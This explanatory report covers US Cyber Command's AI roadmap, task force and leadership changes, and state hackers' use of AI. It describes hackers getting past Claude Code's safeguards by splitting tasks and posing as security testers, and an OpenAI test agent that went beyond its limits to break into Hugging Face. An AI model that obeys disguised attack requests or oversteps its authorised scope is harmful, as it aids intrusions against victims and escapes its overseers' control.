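CyberScoop attributes the specific worry about China and AI to Keith Alexander, Cyber Command's first commander. Readers can easily credit Haugh with the panel's warning about AI because the article opens with the concerns of all four men. Nakasone mentioned deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people) in a list of threats quoted in Defense One's *Ex-NSA leaders say Americans are becoming 'numb' to cyber threats* (2026). Ted Schlein of Ballistic Ventures, the cybersecurity investor that Haugh advises, moderated the panel.

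### State hackers' use of AI since 2024

In November 2025, nineteen months after Haugh's statement, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the first detailed public account of an operation close to the one he had projected. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

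The hackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm testing defences. Claude then examined networks, found and tested flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign.

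Several things weaken this evidence. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same hackers and check its account. The 80 to 90% figure is the company's own estimate, and it measures the amount of work rather than its importance. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

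Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, it matches only part of the projection. China's hackers used AI at every stage to speed up an offensive operation, but they relied on an American commercial product instead of building their own weapon, and they made the main decisions themselves. Using that product also exposed them, because Anthropic could see their activity and close their accounts. A state that ran its own model would leave no such record with an American company, so the public evidence probably understates what states are doing.

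There is less evidence about Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that used an AI model to generate the commands it ran on an infected computer. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model, a publicly available Chinese one, turned prewritten requests into commands for gathering files and information about the computer, a much smaller role than choosing a target or planning an attack.

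The NSA's new leadership has continued to warn about China. *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Joshua Rudd, in written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren before his confirmation, said China was "aggressively" seeking advanced AI chips to speed up work on "AI-enhanced weapons". That term covers far more than cyber weapons.

By August 2026, an accident had provided much stronger evidence that an AI system could carry out an intrusion largely by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards loosened. An agent (a model that takes actions by itself) went beyond the test and got into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It reached internal datasets and credentials, according to *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*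 (Jamison, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute later reported similar incidents, in which agents created fake online identities and tried to insert malicious code into open-source projects.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, called the breach a "watershed moment" and compared it to the Morris Worm. Dave Luber, who also held that post, said advanced AI could enable many more groups to carry out sophisticated attacks. The incident removes much of the doubt about whether a weapon like the one Haugh described could work, but no state was behind it, so it does not show that China or Russia has built one.

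## Using AI in US cyber operations

### The argument for speed

In the April 2024 posture statement, Haugh wrote that AI and big data had transformed his field, and that the advantage would go to the side that stayed ahead in collecting data, building models from it, and "deploying and updating them at-speed and scale". That side would also have to deny its adversaries the same abilities. He wanted the command's data systems to be resilient enough to keep working under attack.

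A week later he spoke at a security conference at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The university's *Key takeaways from the 2024 Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2024) quotes him as saying that "the fast eat the slow" and that the winners would be those who "see first, recognize first, adapt first and apply first".

Haugh's argument is about a repeated cycle, so a single breakthrough would not settle the contest. If a force takes a year to install a better model, the networks it defends and the hackers it faces will have changed by then.

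### Finding an intruder in network records

Some intruders steal an employee's password and use only the tools already on the network, a method called "living off the land". Ordinary antivirus software may miss them because it looks for known malicious files. Hartman, Haugh's temporary successor, told senators in April 2025 that defenders have to detect the intruders' behaviour instead, and that AI would help. His testimony is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

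Every login, file transfer and connection between machines can leave a record. Defenders first collect these records from the whole network in a common format, since an intruder can hide wherever records are missing. They then train a model on each account's normal activity. A payroll clerk might log in on weekdays from one office and open the same three systems. If the clerk's account logs in at 3 a.m. and runs an administrator's tool on an unfamiliar server, the model scores that activity as highly unusual and an analyst looks into it.

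The hard part is avoiding false alarms. Suppose a network produces ten million records a day, ten of them from an intruder, and the model wrongly flags one normal record in a thousand. Even if the model catches all ten, analysts also get about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a thousand is real. If better data and training cut that rate to one false alarm per 100,000 normal records, analysts would get about 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could check.

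Defenders have to keep updating the model because staff change jobs, new software arrives and hackers learn what attracts attention. They also have to protect the model, because an intruder who could see its scores could practise staying below the alarm level, and one who poisoned its training data could make the intrusion look normal.

### The AI Roadmap

Cyber Command had a plan for this work before Haugh took over. U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), part of the annual defense policy act, required the head of Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to write a five-year plan for adopting AI quickly. The act became law on 23 December 2022.

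The plan had to cover AI systems, applications, data and data management. Congress also told the Pentagon's chief AI officer, its undersecretary for research, and the directors of the NSA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, to take part, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. The same section ordered an assessment of the threat from adversaries' use of AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

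The command finished the AI Roadmap in September 2023, about five months before Haugh became commander. As Nakasone's deputy he probably knew the plan well, but his main part in it was carrying it out. In his posture statement he said that more than a dozen partner organisations were helping, and he divided the work into three areas:

- delivering AI tools for every kind of cyber mission, which includes attack as well as defense;
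- countering AI threats and "exploiting emerging opportunities", a phrase he did not explain;
- enabling adoption, which depends on people, data, organisation and infrastructure.

The most detailed public figures come from Michael Clark, U.S. Cyber Command's deputy director of plans and policy, who presented the roadmap at an industry conference in September 2024. The command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024) reports that the roadmap contained more than 100 activities and would start with over 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives. These figures measure the size of the plan, not how many pilots had finished or had given operators a tool they kept using.

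Funding for the plan came later. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the fiscal 2023 defense policy bill included a $50 million increase for AI development at Cyber Command. Such a bill authorises spending but does not supply the money, and the command did not request funds for a separate AI project until its fiscal 2026 budget.

### The AI Task Force

In his Vanderbilt speech on 17 April 2024, Haugh announced the AI Task Force, which would carry out the roadmap. He said it would move the command "from opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption", guided by the command's strategic and tactical objectives. He said cyber operators had already used AI for years, with help from DARPA, universities and government-funded research centres. Under the opportunistic approach, a team might adopt a tool because the team happened to have the right data and a keen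 programmer. A systematic approach would start from the command's most important problems and spread whatever worked to other teams.

He gave the task force three aims, which closely match the roadmap's three areas, and repeated them at TechNet Cyber in June. One was to bring AI closer to daily operations. In July he told an audience of intelligence officials and contractors that the task force was working inside the Cyber National Mission Force, a unit he once led. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM's new AI task force working under elite defensive operations unit* (2024) quotes him saying that when the unit's commander, Maj. Gen. Lorna Mahlock, has "a hard problem, she can use that task force as one of the solutions".

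It made sense to put the task force inside an operational unit, where users can quickly tell its specialists whether a tool helps. Specialists at a headquarters can write a good plan without knowing what slows down a team searching for hackers. The risk is that the unit's urgent problems take up time that the task force owes to the rest of the command.

Another aim was to set policy and standards so that the use of AI would be "responsible, ethical, assured and secure", as AFCEA quotes him. Before operators can rely on a model, someone has to decide what data it may learn from, how much testing it needs and who approves its use. Haugh told the Vanderbilt audience that AI "carries risk" and that "carefully controlled, regulated and transparent" use would protect citizens' rights. He was explaining the NSA's role, but the same concern applies to Cyber Command. Transparency is hard for both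 organisations because so much of their work is classified.

Careful approval also takes time, which can conflict with Haugh's argument for speed. At TechNet Cyber he said the military could not succeed "when our existing processes move slower than the rate of innovation and change". He was talking about developing and buying technology, but a slow safety review can delay a tool just as much. He did not say publicly how the command should choose between care and speed.

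The third aim was to counter AI threats. In July Haugh said the task force was producing material on the weaknesses of large language models, how to secure them and how foreign states could target them. This work overlaps with that of the NSA's AI Security Center.

He also announced a pilot of "autonomous penetration testing" in that speech. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. The new service would use commercial AI to do work that people had done by hand. The pilot belonged to the NSA, not to Cyber Command or its task force. Breaking Defense corrected its article on this point, so other accounts may contain the same mistake.

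### The Senate hearings of March and April 2025

Two Senate hearings on Cyber Command and AI took place within nine days of Haugh's dismissal, but he did not give the public testimony at either.

On 25 March, the same day Haugh appeared before a different committee at the worldwide threats hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on AI in cyber operations. The witnesses in the open session were Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, Dan Tadross of Scale AI and David Ferris of Cohere, according to the committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Experts from Cyber Command, DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office had spoken in a closed session just beforehand, but the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, did not name them.

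The outside witnesses addressed Haugh's argument indirectly. Mitre said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough, which supports Haugh's emphasis on deployment. Tadross complained that the United States was "stuck in a research and pilot mindset", while China's military had issued 81 contracts to language model companies in the first half of 2024. Tadross's company, Scale AI, sells AI services to the Pentagon and gains if the Pentagon buys more. Still, the criticism is fair to put to Cyber Command, whose public evidence of progress at that point was mostly the number of its pilot projects.

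Hartman gave the Cyber Command testimony on 9 April, six days after Haugh lost his post. Rounds asked what the command still needed and what it had done to speed up the roadmap since the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that had alarmed American officials earlier that year.

Hartman replied that a little over a year earlier the command had a good plan on paper but needed to turn it into working tools. So it had moved most of the task force's staff to the Cyber National Mission Force, hired more AI specialists and begun running 90-day pilots. The command could extend a successful pilot across the force, and the team would move on from any that failed or met no need.

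He then said that over the previous twelve months the command had run AI pilot projects to protect the Pentagon's networks at their outer edge, on the devices that carry traffic and on individual computers. It had added language models to its "hunt forward" kits, which American teams take abroad when a partner country invites them to look for hackers in its networks. It had also "integrated large language models into our offensive capabilities". He did not explain what the models did in either case.

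Haugh was in command for almost all of those twelve months, so Hartman's answer is the best public account of what the task force achieved under him. It is less useful as an answer to Rounds, because the move, the hiring and the 90-day pilots seem to have begun well before DeepSeek-R1 appeared and so do not show that the command sped up in response. When Senator Tom Cotton asked in writing whether the command had changed its strategy or investments because of DeepSeek, Hartman answered in a classified annex.

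In another written answer, Hartman told Cotton that AI "copilots", which help a person with a task, and assistants that can carry out tasks themselves were "not yet fielded". The command planned to start introducing them in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Hartman also said that the command had filled only a little over half of its civilian posts, most of them recently created, and that a government hiring freeze was making recruitment harder.

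### The AI programme after Haugh

The programme continued after the change of commander. Hartman (2025), in *Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman*, and Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, repeated Haugh's argument about advantage in nearly his words.

| | Haugh, April 2024 | Hartman, May 2025 | Rudd, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings advantage | "Superiority" in data, models and updates | "Speed and efficiency" in the same activities | The same as Hartman |
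| AI Roadmap | Finished, with work under way | Still guiding the work | Still guiding the work |
| Who leads | Not stated | The Cyber National Mission Force, through its AI Task Force | A general at headquarters, working with the task force |
| Results | AI in use "for years" | A growing series of pilots with effects on operations | A growing series of pilots, many with effects on operations |
| Adversaries | Expected to build autonomous cyber weapons | Face "no inherent obstacle" to similar uses of AI | Use AI for similar purposes |

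Repeated wording is weak evidence of continued work, because a new commander's staff can reuse last year's text. The fiscal 2026 budget request is better evidence, because in it the command created its first dedicated AI project, at a cost of $5 million. That was less than half of one percent of its $1.3 billion research and development plan, and the command moved the money from its operations and maintenance budget, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The project would pay for more 90-day pilots and for common data standards, so that operators could label the data they collected and train models on it.

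*Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the command asked for $138 million for fiscal 2027, more than 27 times as much. In its budget documents, the command argued, much as Haugh did, that operators had to process data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than people could alone.

In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress also required yearly reviews of whether the command's AI investments match the roadmap's milestones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If those reviews become public, they could provide the evidence of results that the commanders' statements lack.

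The leadership changed more than the plan did. In 2025 the command appointed Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, probably the general Rudd meant, to the new post of chief AI officer. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Novotny said he was building systems that let operators switch between models from any supplier, including openly available Chinese models. Being able to switch would protect the command if it lost a tool in a dispute with one company, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic. A Chinese model would need especially careful checks for backdoors.

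In September 2026 Ronzelle Green replaced Novotny. Green had been head of research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. Graham (2026), in *NGA official takes top AI job at Cyber Command*, credits Novotny with pushing the command to embrace AI.

By then, parts of the force were planning to give AI much more of the work. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a task force at Army Cyber Command, the Army's contribution to Cyber Command, had "mapped out" but not necessarily deployed a complete Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents. People normally staff these teams, which find and expel intruders from military networks. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the Army command, said it was constantly refining human oversight of AI, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army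 Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

### Haugh on AI agents and the people who work with them

On the RSAC panel with three other former NSA directors in March 2026, Haugh said that putting AI agents into critical systems raised accountability questions that no existing framework had answered, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). He said organisations needed to know what they had to protect, who was responsible, and what would happen when a system acted without a "human in the loop", a person who approves its actions. The article paraphrases these remarks, so the exact wording may not be his.

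Several people may contribute to a harmful action without any of them choosing it. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent respond to cyber attacks, and the agent mistakes a pump controller for an infected machine and disconnects it. The developer built the model, a contractor connected it to the pumps, a manager gave it permission to act, and the operator on duty may have had no time to stop it. Each can blame another unless they agreed beforehand who is responsible for such a mistake.

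Novotny was more confident a month later, at least about military operations. He told Axios that existing military rules cover the danger of hitting hospitals or schools, and that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". Responsibility is easier to settle in the military than in a company, because a commander answers for an operation whatever tools the unit uses. But keeping a human in the loop doesn't settle how much that person has to understand before approving an action. If an agent proposes hundreds of steps an hour, an officer may approve them without checking, and the speed Haugh argues for makes that more likely.

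The OpenAI agent that went beyond its test and broke into Hugging Face later in 2026 showed that Haugh's concern was practical.

Haugh returned to Vanderbilt in April 2026 and advised students who want to work in cybersecurity. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler, the university's student newspaper, he said they had "better be proficient on the use of models", know how to code, and understand what the tools "do well, what they don't do well". He also told them to build a network of people who would keep them up to date, because the field changes so fast.

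On this view, coding still matters even though AI can write much of the code, because someone who can't read a program will struggle to notice a model's mistakes. Haugh also saw universities as a source of workers who could work on applying AI and protecting critical infrastructure. He pointed to a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin where students gain experience while providing low-cost help.

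The Pentagon has since moved in a similar direction with its own staff, making AI a "fundamental requirement" of cybersecurity training in November 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*.
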